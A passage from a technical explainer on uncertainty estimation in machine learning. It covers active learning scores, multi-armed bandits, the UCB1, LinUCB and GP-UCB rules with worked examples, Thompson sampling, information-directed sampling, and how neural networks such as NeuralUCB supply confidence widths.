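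In tests by Lahlou and colleagues, the method found the highest point of a ten-variable function with many false peaks, where a standard Gaussian-process method got stuck. On photographs of house numbers, which a classifier of animals and vehicles had never seen, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the actual errors, compared with 0.38 for a deep ensemble. But the test functions had no noise, and the researchers did not subtract noise in the image experiment or in another on drug combinations. These experiments show that a second model can predict errors, but not that it can separate reducible error from noise.

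### Reducible by which data?

These methods all claim to measure epistemic uncertainty, but they measure different things. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and co-authors argue that two words cannot cover all the quantities researchers want to discuss. They found three meanings for each:

| "Aleatoric" | "Epistemic" |
|---|---|
| Randomness in the process that produces the data | Uncertainty about the model's weights |
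| The model's uncertainty after unlimited data | The fall in the model's uncertainty that unlimited data would bring |
| The average entropy of the members' predictions | BALD |

Many settings of the weights can give the same predictions, so uncertainty about the weights may not affect the answers. The BALD score can also be far from the reduction in predictive uncertainty that unlimited data would bring. For example, suppose a coin has never been tossed and every bias is equally plausible. Its BALD score is 0.28 bits. If the coin is fair, endless tosses won't reduce the uncertainty about the next toss, but if it always lands heads, they will reduce it by a full bit. The score averages these reductions over the model's own beliefs, which may be wrong when there are few data.

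The same paper offers an explanation for why BALD can still be useful. In simple models where the exact answer was available, BALD was closer to the information the next observation would give about the parameters than to the long-run fall in uncertainty. Active learning collects labels a few at a time, so the short-run information matters more. Bickford Smith and co-authors prefer to start from the decision at hand and ask how much a particular way of collecting data would reduce the expected loss.

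Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether a perfect estimate of reducible error would select good examples. They used images that several people had labelled, so that the spread of answers could stand in for the true probabilities. They could then calculate how far the current model's loss on each image exceeded the best possible loss, and request labels for the images where this excess was largest.

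On seven image datasets, with three seeds and up to 4,500 labels, this did little better than random selection and often did worse. When each new image came with all of its annotators' votes, average accuracy was between 2.8% lower and 1.4% higher than with random selection. With only the majority label, it was between 7.4% lower and 0.5% higher, and on six of the seven datasets it was lower with every seed. Standard scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, did better in 79 of 81 comparisons. The exception was estimating people's ages from photographs, where choosing by the true excess error reduced the test error by 2.8% with all the votes and 7.5% with one label per image.

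This is probably because the excess error describes one input, whereas the value of a label depends on how much it improves predictions across all inputs. A strange photograph can have a large excess error even if labeling it would not improve predictions for other photographs. The best score for choosing a single input to label is the expected fall in error over all inputs after retraining. Calculating this exactly requires retraining the model for every candidate and every possible label, which would take 100,000 training runs for a pool of 10,000 images and ten classes. EPIG can be seen as an approximation that avoids the retraining.

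The evidence is mixed, though. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) describes a test on small ImageNet images for which the exact epistemic uncertainty was also known. Selecting images by epistemic uncertainty beat random selection, and it needed 47.8% fewer labels than selecting by entropy to reach the same accuracy midway through the budget. Differences in the images or in the amount of label noise may explain the conflicting results.

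### Active learning against random sampling

*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that the published performance of random sampling differs by as much as 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings. A gain of a few points over a single random run is therefore weak evidence that a method for selecting data is better than random sampling.

One of the clearest gains comes from *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026), which studies materials whose repeating structure controls light. Starting from 50 labels, selection by uncertainty needed an average of 935 labels over ten runs (95% confidence interval 870 to 1,000) to match the error that random sampling reached with 2,500. A deep ensemble and a single network with a Bayesian last layer did about equally well.

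Results on standard image benchmarks are less impressive when the effect of selecting the data is separated from the effect of the model. On CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues started with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds, using three seeds. Accuracy averaged over the rounds was 77.6% for a single network with random selection and 83.1% for a five-network ensemble that selected data by its own disagreement. Most of that gap may come from averaging five networks. When the same kind of single network was used with data selected by two other scores, accuracy was 78.6% and 77.5%.

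In a similar test with five seeds, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026, *probly*) found that ensembles matched a single network using margin sampling even when the ensembles selected inputs at random. Margin sampling picks the inputs whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities. On two tabular datasets, with ten runs and 1,000 new labels per round, no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most did not even beat one with random selection. Scores that included aleatoric uncertainty did better than purely epistemic ones. Hofman and colleagues suggest that this is because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful.

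Choosing varied examples can matter as much as choosing uncertain ones. In a comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), the final accuracies were:

| Selection method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 61.9% ± 0.3 |
| BALD | 62.8% ± 0.3 |
| BatchBALD | 63.1% ± 0.4 |
| Margin sampling | 63.4% ± 0.2 |
| Coreset, which picks inputs far from those already labelled | 64.0% ± 0.5 |
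| BADGE, which looks for inputs that are both uncertain and varied | 64.6% ± 0.4 |

BALD's gain is larger than the spread between runs, but it is only a third of BADGE's.

The best score also changes with the task. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), the most efficient epistemic score was disagreement about the predicted label, which ignores differences in probability that leave the top answer unchanged. In *Decoupled PFNs* (2026), a study of a network pretrained for tabular data, epistemic selection was much better than random on three datasets, including New York taxi trips, but no score was best on every dataset. Selecting data by uncertainty can fail when the target inputs differ greatly from the training data. In a materials study, *When Active Learning Fails* (2025), no uncertainty estimate beat random selection over five seeds when the targets were compounds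 containing fluorine.

### Language models

Labels for language models can be expensive, with specialist translation costing up to $5 a sentence. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B, to translate from English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino. They compared six selection scores with random selection, using 100 examples and three seeds.

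The scores beat random selection in only 7 of 54 cases, by less than two points on a 100-point measure of translation quality. At the study's 5% significance level, chance alone could produce about three wins. BALD had three of the seven. Its largest gain was with Gemma 2 on Afrikaans, where it scored 60.0 against 58.1 for random selection. With the small Flan-T5 model on Filipino, it scored 19.8 against 31.2 for random selection, and its results varied widely between seeds.

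To find out why, Flores and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 random sets of 100 examples each and checked whether sets with higher scores led to better translations. The correlation between BALD scores and translation quality was between −0.09 and 0.09 in all nine combinations of model and language. All the scores together, including measures of how varied the examples were, explained only 5% to 15% of the differences in quality. The models also improved more from training on sentences they could already translate fairly well, whereas active learning tends to avoid the easiest sentences.

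Results for small budgets differ in summarisation. *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports that selection helped most at about 150 examples and that random sampling caught up as the budget grew. In one setting, random sampling needed 1,600 examples to reach 90% of the performance of training on the full dataset, fewer than any selection method.

In the translation experiments, the order of the training examples affected quality more than the choice of examples. Order is part of training noise, so a team with only 100 translations might gain more from averaging several fine-tuning runs than from choosing the sentences carefully. Flores and colleagues did not test this.

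## What is the upper-confidence-bound rule, and why does it work?

In active learning, a label usually costs the same whichever example it belongs to. But when a website shows a visitor a dull article to learn about it, the site may lose a click that a better article would have received. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule keeps such losses small by adding an uncertainty estimate, called the confidence width, to each predicted reward.

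### Bandits and regret

Statisticians call this kind of task a multi-armed bandit problem, after an imaginary slot machine with several arms. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, suggest medical trials as a more worthwhile application. Patients arrive one at a time, and a doctor must give each one of several treatments whose effects are initially unknown. For each patient, the doctor sees only how the chosen treatment worked.

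The usual measure of success is regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If the gap of an option is the best option's average reward minus its own, then

regret = sum over options of (gap × expected number of times chosen)

For example, if a website shows an article with a 4% click rate 1,000 times when the best article has a 5% rate, its regret is 10 clicks. If regret grows in proportion to the number of trials, the learner keeps losing the same amount per trial on average. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero.

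A learner that tries every option once and then always chooses the one with the best average so far can get stuck on a bad option. Suppose one option pays €1 with probability 0.9 and another pays €1 with probability 0.1. With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the good option pays nothing on its first trial and the bad one pays. The good option's average is then 0 and the bad option's average stays above 0, so the learner never tries the good option again. This event alone adds 0.01 × 0.8 × 10,000 = €80 to the expected regret over 10,000 trials, and €800 over 100,000 trials. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example with the same 1% chance of failure. It also reports that this greedy strategy can do well when there are many options, because moving from one disappointing option to the next makes it explore without a separate exploration rule.

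*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows that the problem extends well beyond this small example. When rewards are a linear, polynomial or smooth function of the option, the greedy strategy has some chance of getting stuck forever in almost every problem, though the chance may be very small. Results are more mixed when each trial comes with new information, such as a description of the visitor, because differences between visitors can lead the learner to try different options without deliberate exploration.

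Another way to avoid getting stuck is to choose at random some of the time. If the learner does this with a fixed probability, regret still grows linearly, because it never stops choosing at random. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that regret grows only logarithmically if this probability falls as 1/t, where t is the number of trials so far. But setting the rate requires knowing a lower bound on the gap between the best and second-best options. In their experiments, this method almost always did best when they tuned it to the problem, but much worse otherwise.

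### The UCB1 rule

Auer and colleagues also proposed a rule called UCB1, which needs to know only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner tries each option once. After that, it always chooses the option with the highest value of

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of times the learner has tried option i. Here is one choice, after 110 trials:

| | Option A | Option B |
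|---|---|---|
| Trials | 100 | 10 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Confidence width | √(2 ln 110 / 100) = 0.31 | √(2 ln 110 / 10) = 0.97 |
| Score | 0.91 | 1.47 |

The rule chooses B, although A has the better average. If B kept averaging 0.5, the rule would choose it 48 times in a row before returning to A. By then B would have had 58 trials, and both scores would be about 0.92.

The width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average is far from its true mean. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that the average is too high by w or more is at most e^(−2nw²), and the same limit holds for being too low. With w = √(2 ln t / n), this limit is t⁻⁴, or about one in 146 million at t = 110. B's upper bound of 1.47 is above the maximum possible reward of 1, so its width is clearly larger than it needs to be.

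The ln t term makes an option's width grow slowly while the learner tries other options, so the learner eventually retries even an option that did badly at first.

### Why poor options get few trials

Regret depends only on how often the learner chooses each poor option. Auer and colleagues limit that number as follows:

1. If the rule chooses a poor option, its score must be at least as high as the best option's score.
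2. This requires at least one of three things. Either the best option's average is too low by at least its width, or the poor option's average is too high by at least its width, or twice the poor option's width is larger than its gap. To see why, suppose that neither average is that far out. The best option's score is then above its true mean, and the poor option's score is below its own true mean plus two widths. The poor option can only win if two widths cover the gap.
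3. The two errors in the averages are rare. For any given numbers of trials of the two options, each has a probability of at most t⁻⁴. There are at most t² combinations of these numbers, so the total probability at trial t is at most 2/t². Summed over all t, this comes to π²/3, or about 3.3 mistaken choices in all.
4. Twice the width stops covering the gap once the poor option has had 8 ln T / gap² trials, where T is the total number of trials planned.

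Adding these up, the expected number of times the rule chooses a poor option is at most

8 ln T / gap² + 1 + π²/3

and multiplying by the gap gives that option's contribution to regret, which is 8 ln T / gap plus a small constant. The argument works because choosing an option narrows its width. If the learner chooses a poor option because it knows little about it, the choice itself supplies some of the missing data.

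Suppose the true average rewards of A and B are 0.6 and 0.5. In a million trials, the rule should choose B at most about 11,060 times, for a regret of at most about 1,100. In 10,000 trials, the limit is about 7,370 choices of B, so the guarantee is weak.

Options with small gaps take longest to rule out, but choosing one by mistake loses less reward. With two options, regret is at most gap × T and also at most roughly 8 ln T / gap. The two limits are equal when the gap is √(8 ln T / T), and both are then √(8T ln T). For a million trials, this worst-case gap is about 0.01 and the regret is at most about 10,500. Guarantees for more complicated models usually also limit regret to growing roughly as √T, whatever the gaps are.

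### How much better could a rule be?

Lai and Robbins had already shown in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically for rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem. In the long run, such a rule must choose each poor option at least about ln T / D times, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the poor option's rewards and the best option's. D measures how much evidence an average trial of the poor option gives that it is worse than the best one.

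Their proof compares the actual problem with one in which the poor option has a slightly higher expected reward than the original best option. A rule that tries the poor option too few times collects too little data to distinguish the two problems. It would therefore behave the same way in both, and neglect that option in the second problem, where it is the best choice.

For normally distributed rewards with variance v, D = gap²/(2v). For options that pay 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.6, D is 0.0204, so any such rule must try the worse option about 49 ln T times. The guarantee for UCB1 is 800 ln T, about 16 times as many. A more complicated rule by Auer and colleagues brings the figure arbitrarily close to 50 ln T. They also tried a simple change, which replaces the width with

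√((ln t / nᵢ) · min(¼, estimated variance))

The estimated variance includes a margin for its own uncertainty, and ¼ is the largest variance a reward between 0 and 1 can have. In the example above, the change reduces the scores to 0.71 for A and 0.84 for B. The learner still chooses B, but would return to A sooner. The change did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all of their experiments, although they could not prove a limit on its regret.

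Upper confidence bounds are older than UCB1. In 1985, Lai and Robbins proposed a rule that compares the estimated mean of the arm that currently looks best with an upper bound for each other arm, and proved that it reaches their lower limit on regret in the long run. *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Lai, 1987) showed that a class of such rules is optimal in the long run, both for a fixed problem and on average over a prior distribution of problems. The bounds in the 1985 rule are generally hard to compute, so UCB1's simple formula was useful.

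### Linear rewards

UCB1 learns about each option separately, so it is poorly suited to a news site with thousands of articles, each shown only a few times. If we describe each option by a list of d features, x, and assume that its average reward is a weighted sum of them, xᵀθ, then trying one option also provides evidence about others with similar features.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used this assumption in a rule called LinUCB:

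score = xᵀθ̂ + α √(xᵀM⁻¹x)

M = I + sum of xₛxₛᵀ over past trials s

Here θ̂ is the ridge regression estimate of the weights. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The matrix M measures how much evidence there is in each direction of the feature space, so its inverse is large in directions with little evidence. In the simplest version, each article has its own weights and the features describe both the visitor and the article, but the formula also works when all the options share one θ.

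Suppose there are two features, sport and politics, and the learner has shown 99 pure sport articles and three pure politics articles. M then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The width is 0.1α for another sport article and 0.5α for another politics article. An article that is half of each has a width of √(0.25/100 + 0.25/4) · α, or about 0.25α, even though the learner has never shown one. If every option had its own feature, the width for an option shown n times would be α/√(n + 1), nearly the same form as in UCB1.

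For α, Li and colleagues used 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), where δ is the probability that the true reward lies outside the interval. For δ = 5%, α is about 2.4. This formula assumes that the rewards are independent of one another once we know the features, but a bandit learner chooses its next option on the basis of earlier rewards. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), point out that several papers, including the one by Li and colleagues, overlooked this. They proved that the following multiplier is valid at every trial at once:

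R √(d · ln((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + S√λ

R measures the size of the noise and is 0.5 for clicks. L and S are upper limits on the lengths of x and θ, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With ten features, 10,000 trials, δ = 5%, and L, S and λ all set to 1, the multiplier is about 6.5 instead of 2.4.

With these widths, regret is at most about d√T, leaving out logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The bound doesn't depend on the number of options, which can be infinite. The ordinary bandit is the special case in which each option has its own feature.

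### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process makes a weaker assumption, which is that similar options have similar average rewards. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed the corresponding rule, GP-UCB:

score = μ(x) + √β · s(x)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k(x)

K and k(x) hold similarities as in the NTK formula, with past trials in place of training inputs, and v is the variance of the reward noise. The predicted reward μ(x) is a weighted sum of past rewards, calculated like the seed average of a very wide network but with v in place of λn.

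The variance s²(x) starts at k(x, x), the uncertainty before any trials, and the second term subtracts the uncertainty that the trials have removed. If the starting variance is 1, v is 0.25, and the learner has tried a single option once, the variance at that option is now 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2. At an option with a similarity of 0.5 to it, the variance is 0.8, and at an unrelated option it is still 1. The rewards do not appear in the formula, so the width depends only on which options the learner has tried.

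For N options, Srinivas and colleagues set β = 2 ln(Nt²π²/(6δ)) at trial t. With 1,000 options and δ = 10%, as in one of their experiments, the rule adds about 6.2 standard deviations at the hundredth trial. They found that the rule worked better when they divided β by five, which reduces the bonus to about 2.8 standard deviations.

Their proof resembles the one for UCB1. If all the confidence intervals hold, the regret of any one trial is at most twice the width of the chosen option. A trial with a large width also provides a lot of information, namely ½ ln(1 + s²/v). The learner can't keep having large widths without learning a great deal, and there is a limit to how much it can learn in T trials, called the maximum information gain, γ_T. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

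regret ≤ √(C · T · β · γ_T), where C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/v)

How fast γ_T grows depends on how smooth the reward function is. Srinivas and colleagues calculated it for three common kernels:

| Kernel | Growth of γ_T | Regret, leaving out other logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, d features | d ln T | d√T |
| Squared exponential (very smooth functions of d variables) | (ln T)^(d+1) | √(T (ln T)^(d+1)) |
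| Matérn (rougher functions, with smoothness ν) | T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) · ln T | T^((ν+d(d+1))/(2ν+d(d+1))) |

For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, regret grows as T^0.64 with one variable and as T^0.9 with four, which is barely slower than linear. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) improves on this, showing that the same rule's regret grows as about √T for Matérn kernels that are smooth enough, again leaving out logarithmic factors.

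Both results assume that the reward function is a random draw from the Gaussian process that the learner uses. For a fixed function known only to be smooth, Srinivas and colleagues proved a weaker limit of about γ_T√T. According to *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025), the best known algorithms for that case achieve about √(Tγ_T).

### What the width measures

None of the three models uses a random seed, so the same data always give the same estimate. With no training noise, the width reflects only the uncertainty that remains given the data.

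This is easiest to see for UCB1. The average of n rewards between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n. UCB1's width is 2√(2 ln t) times this bound, or 6.1 times at t = 110 for both A and B. At a fixed t, the squared width shrinks as 1/n, as does the sampling term σ²/n in the variance formula.

For linear rewards, the squared width (without α) splits exactly into two parts:

xᵀM⁻¹x = xᵀM⁻¹(M − I)M⁻¹x + xᵀM⁻²x

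If the noise has a variance of 1, the first part is the sampling uncertainty, which is the variance of the prediction if the learner repeated the same trials with the same options and got fresh rewards. If the true weights are typically about 1 in size, the second part is the expected squared error from the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

For an option with its own feature and n trials, the two parts are n/(n + 1)² and 1/(n + 1)². Before the first trial they are 0 and 1. The first part is 0 because the estimate isn't based on any rewards yet, so redrawing rewards can't change it. Without the second part, an untried option would have no bonus. After nine trials the parts are 0.09 and 0.01, so the width comes almost entirely from sampling uncertainty. The sum of the two parts is 1/(n + 1), which falls with every trial.

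A Gaussian process works the same way. Its width is largest at inputs unlike any the learner has tried, which is also where the seeds disagreed most in the rent example. The formula guarantees that collecting data there will reduce the width, but collecting data where neural networks disagree is not guaranteed to reduce their disagreement. The width also doesn't include the shared error that arises if, for example, the true rewards are not linear.

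### Uncertain options that cannot be best

In the linear model, UCB and active learning measure uncertainty in the same way. Li and colleagues note that a trial of x reduces the entropy of the weights by ½ ln(1 + xᵀM⁻¹x), which is the BALD score for this model. It always ranks options in the same order as the width, so the two methods differ only because UCB adds the predicted reward. That changes which options the learner tries:

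| Option | Predicted reward | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

BALD selects C, the greedy strategy selects D and UCB selects E. Option C is the most uncertain, but even its upper bound is below D's predicted reward, so learning more about C is unlikely to change the decision.

Srinivas and colleagues compared the same alternatives for Gaussian processes. Always choosing the option with the largest s(x) learns the whole function efficiently, collecting at least 63% of the information that the best possible set of trials would. But this rule doesn't use the rewards, so it keeps sampling regions that are clearly poor. In a test to find the warmest place in a building with 46 temperature sensors, GP-UCB had clearly lower regret than choosing by s(x) alone or by the prediction alone.

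### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores without calculating a confidence width. The learner starts with a prior distribution over the options' average rewards and updates it after each trial. To choose an option, it draws one set of average rewards from the current distribution and picks the option with the highest. The learner therefore chooses each option with a probability equal to the current probability that the option is best.

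In the example with A and B, suppose that all average rewards between 0 and 1 were equally likely before any trials. After 100 trials of A and 10 of B, there is about a 26% chance that B is better, so Thompson sampling chooses B about a quarter of the time. UCB1 would be certain to choose B, and would do so 48 times in a row if B's average stayed the same.

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, showed that Thompson sampling is closely related to UCB. Given the data so far, the option Thompson sampling chooses has the same probability distribution as the truly best option, so any upper bound calculated from the data has the same expected value for both. For any valid bounds, the expected loss is therefore limited by how far the chosen option's upper bound exceeds its true reward, as it is for UCB, even though Thompson sampling does not calculate the bounds.

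That is a practical advantage when good confidence widths are hard to derive. However, the guarantee covers average regret over problems drawn from the prior, so regret on a particular problem can be higher. A wrong prior also weakens the guarantee. If the learner's prior gives some problems as little as half their true probability, the limit on average regret doubles.

### When optimism wastes trials

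UCB and Thompson sampling try only options that might be best. This normally works well, but sometimes an option that is certainly not the best can reveal which one is. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give an example with K ordinary options, of which one pays 1 and the rest pay 0. An additional option pays 1/(2j), where j is the number of the winning option. It never pays more than 0.5, but a single trial identifies the winner. UCB and Thompson sampling never choose it. With K = 100, they try the ordinary options one at a time and fail 49.5 times on average before they find the winner.

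Russo and Van Roy proposed choosing options so as to minimise

(expected regret)² / (expected information about which option is best)

Information-directed sampling favors options with a low ratio of squared expected regret to information gained. In the example with 100 options, an ordinary option has an expected regret of 0.99 and provides 0.08 bits of information, for a ratio of about 12. The revealing option has an expected regret of 0.97 and provides 6.6 bits, for a ratio of about 0.14. The learner chooses the revealing option once and then always chooses the winner. In general, the rule may have to choose at random, but never among more than two options.

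The ratio counts only information about which option is best. Russo and Van Roy show why with the example of a shop that can display any number of products and is paid according to how much the customer likes the one they pick. Displaying everything is always best, but a learner that gets a bonus for any information about the customer's tastes may keep hiding the favourite products to find out how the customer ranks the rest. Restricting the bonus to information about the best option is similar to replacing BALD with EPIG in active learning.

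Optimism can also waste trials in ordinary linear problems, as Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, proved with three options. The true weights are (1, 0), and α is now the constant that sets the size of the learner's confidence region:

| Option | Features | Average reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (1 − ε, 8αε) | 1 − ε | ε |

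Options 1 and 3 are almost the same, and the second weight determines which is better. A trial of option 2 measures that weight directly but gives up a full unit of reward. A trial of option 3 gives up only ε, but the weight affects its reward so little that the learner needs a huge number of trials to detect the effect.

For small ε, the best strategy is to try option 2 about 128α² ln T times, which gives a regret of the same size. An optimistic learner stops choosing option 2 after only about 4α ln T trials, because the option's upper bound has then fallen below 1, the reward of the best option. It must get the rest of the information from option 3. With α = 2 and ε = 0.001, the optimistic learner's regret is at least about 1,970 ln T, compared with 512 ln T for the best strategy. With ε = 0.0001, it is about 19,700 ln T, while the best strategy's regret does not increase. Thompson sampling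 has the same problem, because it soon becomes very unlikely to draw weights that make option 2 the best.

*Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) confirmed this in simulations of a similar three-option problem, where LinUCB and a linear version of Thompson sampling had much higher regret than a version of information-directed sampling.

These examples are extreme, and Lattimore and Szepesvári's result concerns only the long run. They accept that optimism and Thompson sampling are both close to optimal in their worst case over all problems. They also designed a strategy that reaches the best possible long-run regret, but they call it extraordinarily naive, since it throws away all its data and switches to UCB if its early estimates are wrong. Information-directed sampling is more practical, but calculating the information about the best option can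 take a lot of compute when there are many options, while UCB needs only a prediction and a width for each option.

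## How does a neural network supply the confidence width?

The UCB rule needs a predicted reward and a confidence width for every option. A neural network trained on past trials gives the prediction, but its output does not measure how much information those trials provide about that option.

UCB1 calculates its width from trial counts, which are useless when every input is new. If a site describes each visitor by 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible descriptions, and 100 articles make about 100 million combinations of visitor and article. Almost all of these have a count of zero, so a rule that starts by trying every combination once would never finish doing so.

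Counting similar inputs instead of identical ones requires a definition of "similar". As Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a bonus for rare inputs works only if the measure of rarity happens to suit the task, because the learner does not learn that measure from the rewards. In the earlier example with 99 sport articles and three politics articles, an article that is half sport and half politics has a count of zero, so a rule based on counts would rank it above another politics article. The linear model gives it only half the width of a politics article, because trials of both sport and politics articles provide evidence about it.

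### NeuralUCB

LinUCB measures similarity with features that someone has chosen by hand. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, took the features from the network instead. For each input, they calculate the gradient of the output, a list showing how much the prediction would change if each weight moved slightly. If two inputs have similar gradients, training on one also changes the prediction for the other, so a trial of one is evidence about both. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, repeats these steps:

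1. For each option x, calculate the network's prediction f(x) and its gradient g(x).
2. Calculate each option's score from the formula below, and choose the option with the highest score.
3. Observe the reward.
4. Add the chosen option's gradient to the matrix Z.
5. Retrain the network on all past trials, starting from the original random weights, with a penalty for moving away from them.

The score is

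score = f(x) + γ √(g(x)ᵀ Z⁻¹ g(x) / h)

Z = λI + (1/h) · sum of g(xₛ)g(xₛ)ᵀ over past trials s

Here h is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ has the same role as α in LinUCB. If the gradients are fixed, the square root equals, up to a constant factor, the width from a Gaussian process with the NTK as its kernel, because the NTK of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients.

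Suppose a network has one input and two hidden neurons, the first active only for positive inputs and the second only for negative ones. Before any trials, the width is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1. With λ = 1, nine trials at x = 1 reduce the width there to √(1/10), or about 0.32. The width at x = −1 is still 1, because the trials provided no evidence about the weights that affect the output there.

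Like the LinUCB width, this one combines sampling uncertainty with uncertainty about directions that the trials have not covered. It leaves out training noise. Zhou and colleagues arrange the initial weights in two halves whose outputs cancel, so the untrained network outputs zero for every input. In NTK theory, the seed affects predictions only through that output, so the predictions would have no training noise.

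### What the guarantee requires

Zhou and colleagues proved that the regret of NeuralUCB is at most about d̃√T, leaving out logarithmic factors. The effective dimension d̃ replaces the number of features in the linear bound:

d̃ = ln det(I + H/λ) / ln(1 + TK/λ)

K is the number of options per trial, and H is the matrix of NTK similarities among all TK inputs the learner meets. The numerator is twice the information gain, as defined in GP-UCB, from trying all of those inputs. If the inputs vary in only a few directions that affect the kernel, d̃ stays small even when the network has millions of weights.

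Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, note that d̃ can grow as fast as √T when the options change from trial to trial. The bound then grows as fast as T, a rate that any rule achieves, even choosing at random. The bound also contains a term for how poorly the reward function suits the kernel. NeuralUCB assumes only that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its guarantee is weak if this term is large.

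The proof also requires an extremely wide network. One condition is that h, the number of neurons per layer, grows at least as T⁷, which for 10,000 trials is 10²⁸, before other factors. The experiments used 20 neurons on artificial data and 100 on real data. Zhou and colleagues say that the condition is probably stricter than necessary. They also replaced the γ from the proof with a constant chosen by trying several values.

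### The cost of the matrix

Z has a row and a column for every weight. In the experiments on artificial data, the network had 420 weights and Z had about 176,000 entries. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the network had about 784,000 weights, so Z would have had more than 600 billion entries. For real data, Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the diagonal of Z.

Keeping only the diagonal of the matrix ignores relations between weights. Suppose the gradients for two weights were both 1 in each of nine trials. The trials give information about the sum of the two weights but none about their difference. With λ = 1, and leaving out the division by h, the full matrix gives a width of 1.41 for an input with gradients 1 and −1, the same as before any trials. The diagonal gives 0.45, so the learner treats this input as fairly well known.

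Keeping only the diagonal of the evidence matrix, as NeuralUCB does, is less harmful than one might expect. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) tested this approximation in linear problems, and in one simulation it gave even lower regret than the exact calculation. Inverting the full matrix first and then keeping the diagonal gave high regret as the number of features grew.

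### How NeuralUCB performed

Zhou and colleagues ran 10,000 trials, each with four options, on three artificial reward functions, two quadratic and one cosine. They also turned four classification datasets into bandit problems of 15,000 trials. In each trial, the learner sees an example, picks a class and finds out only whether it was right. Each wrong answer adds 1 to the regret. They repeated every experiment ten times.

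LinUCB failed to learn on nearly all of the tasks because the rewards were not linear. NeuralUCB had much lower regret, and a network that sometimes chose at random (ε-greedy) fell between the two. Bootstrapped networks came close to NeuralUCB on some datasets but took more compute. For every method, the researchers reported results from the settings that worked best on the same task, which a learner in use could not know in advance.

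The experiments also included a version closer to the theory, a linear model that uses the gradients at the initial weights as fixed features and never trains the network. It did worse than NeuralUCB. The proof relies on trained networks behaving almost like this linear model, so the result suggests that part of NeuralUCB's practical advantage comes from behaviour the proof does not cover.

### A linear model on the last layer

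The most common way to avoid the large matrix is to calculate the width from the last layer alone. The last hidden layer outputs a vector z of perhaps 100 numbers, and a linear model predicts the reward from z. The width is √(zᵀM⁻¹z), as in LinUCB, with z as the features. The matrix M then has 10,000 entries instead of billions.

Riquelme and colleagues used this method with Thompson sampling and called it Neural Linear. They updated the linear model after every trial, because that takes little compute, and retrained the network only every 20 trials. Each retraining changes the features, so they had to pass all past inputs through the new network and rebuild the matrix.

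The width measures the same two things as NeuralUCB's, but only for the last layer's weights. It is computed as if the features were correct, so an error in them does not widen the interval, and more trials of the same kind narrow it even if the features are wrong. For example, if the network has not yet learned that the time of day affects clicks, it may give morning and evening visitors nearly the same features. A thousand morning trials would then make the width small for evening visitors too.

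### Ensembles and what their spread leaves out

With an ensemble, the learner can use the average prediction plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' predictions as the UCB score. It can also choose one member at random and take the option that member predicts to be best, which resembles Thompson sampling. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) calls ensembles with different random starts a dominant tool for measuring epistemic uncertainty for high-dimensional inputs. Members of the compute-saving ensembles described earlier, which share part of their training or differ only in their LoRA matrices, disagree less and would give narrower widths.

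If only the seeds differ, the spread measures training noise. Suppose there is a single option, each member starts from a random prediction with a variance of 1, and a penalty of the same strength as one trial pulls it towards that start. After n trials the member's prediction is

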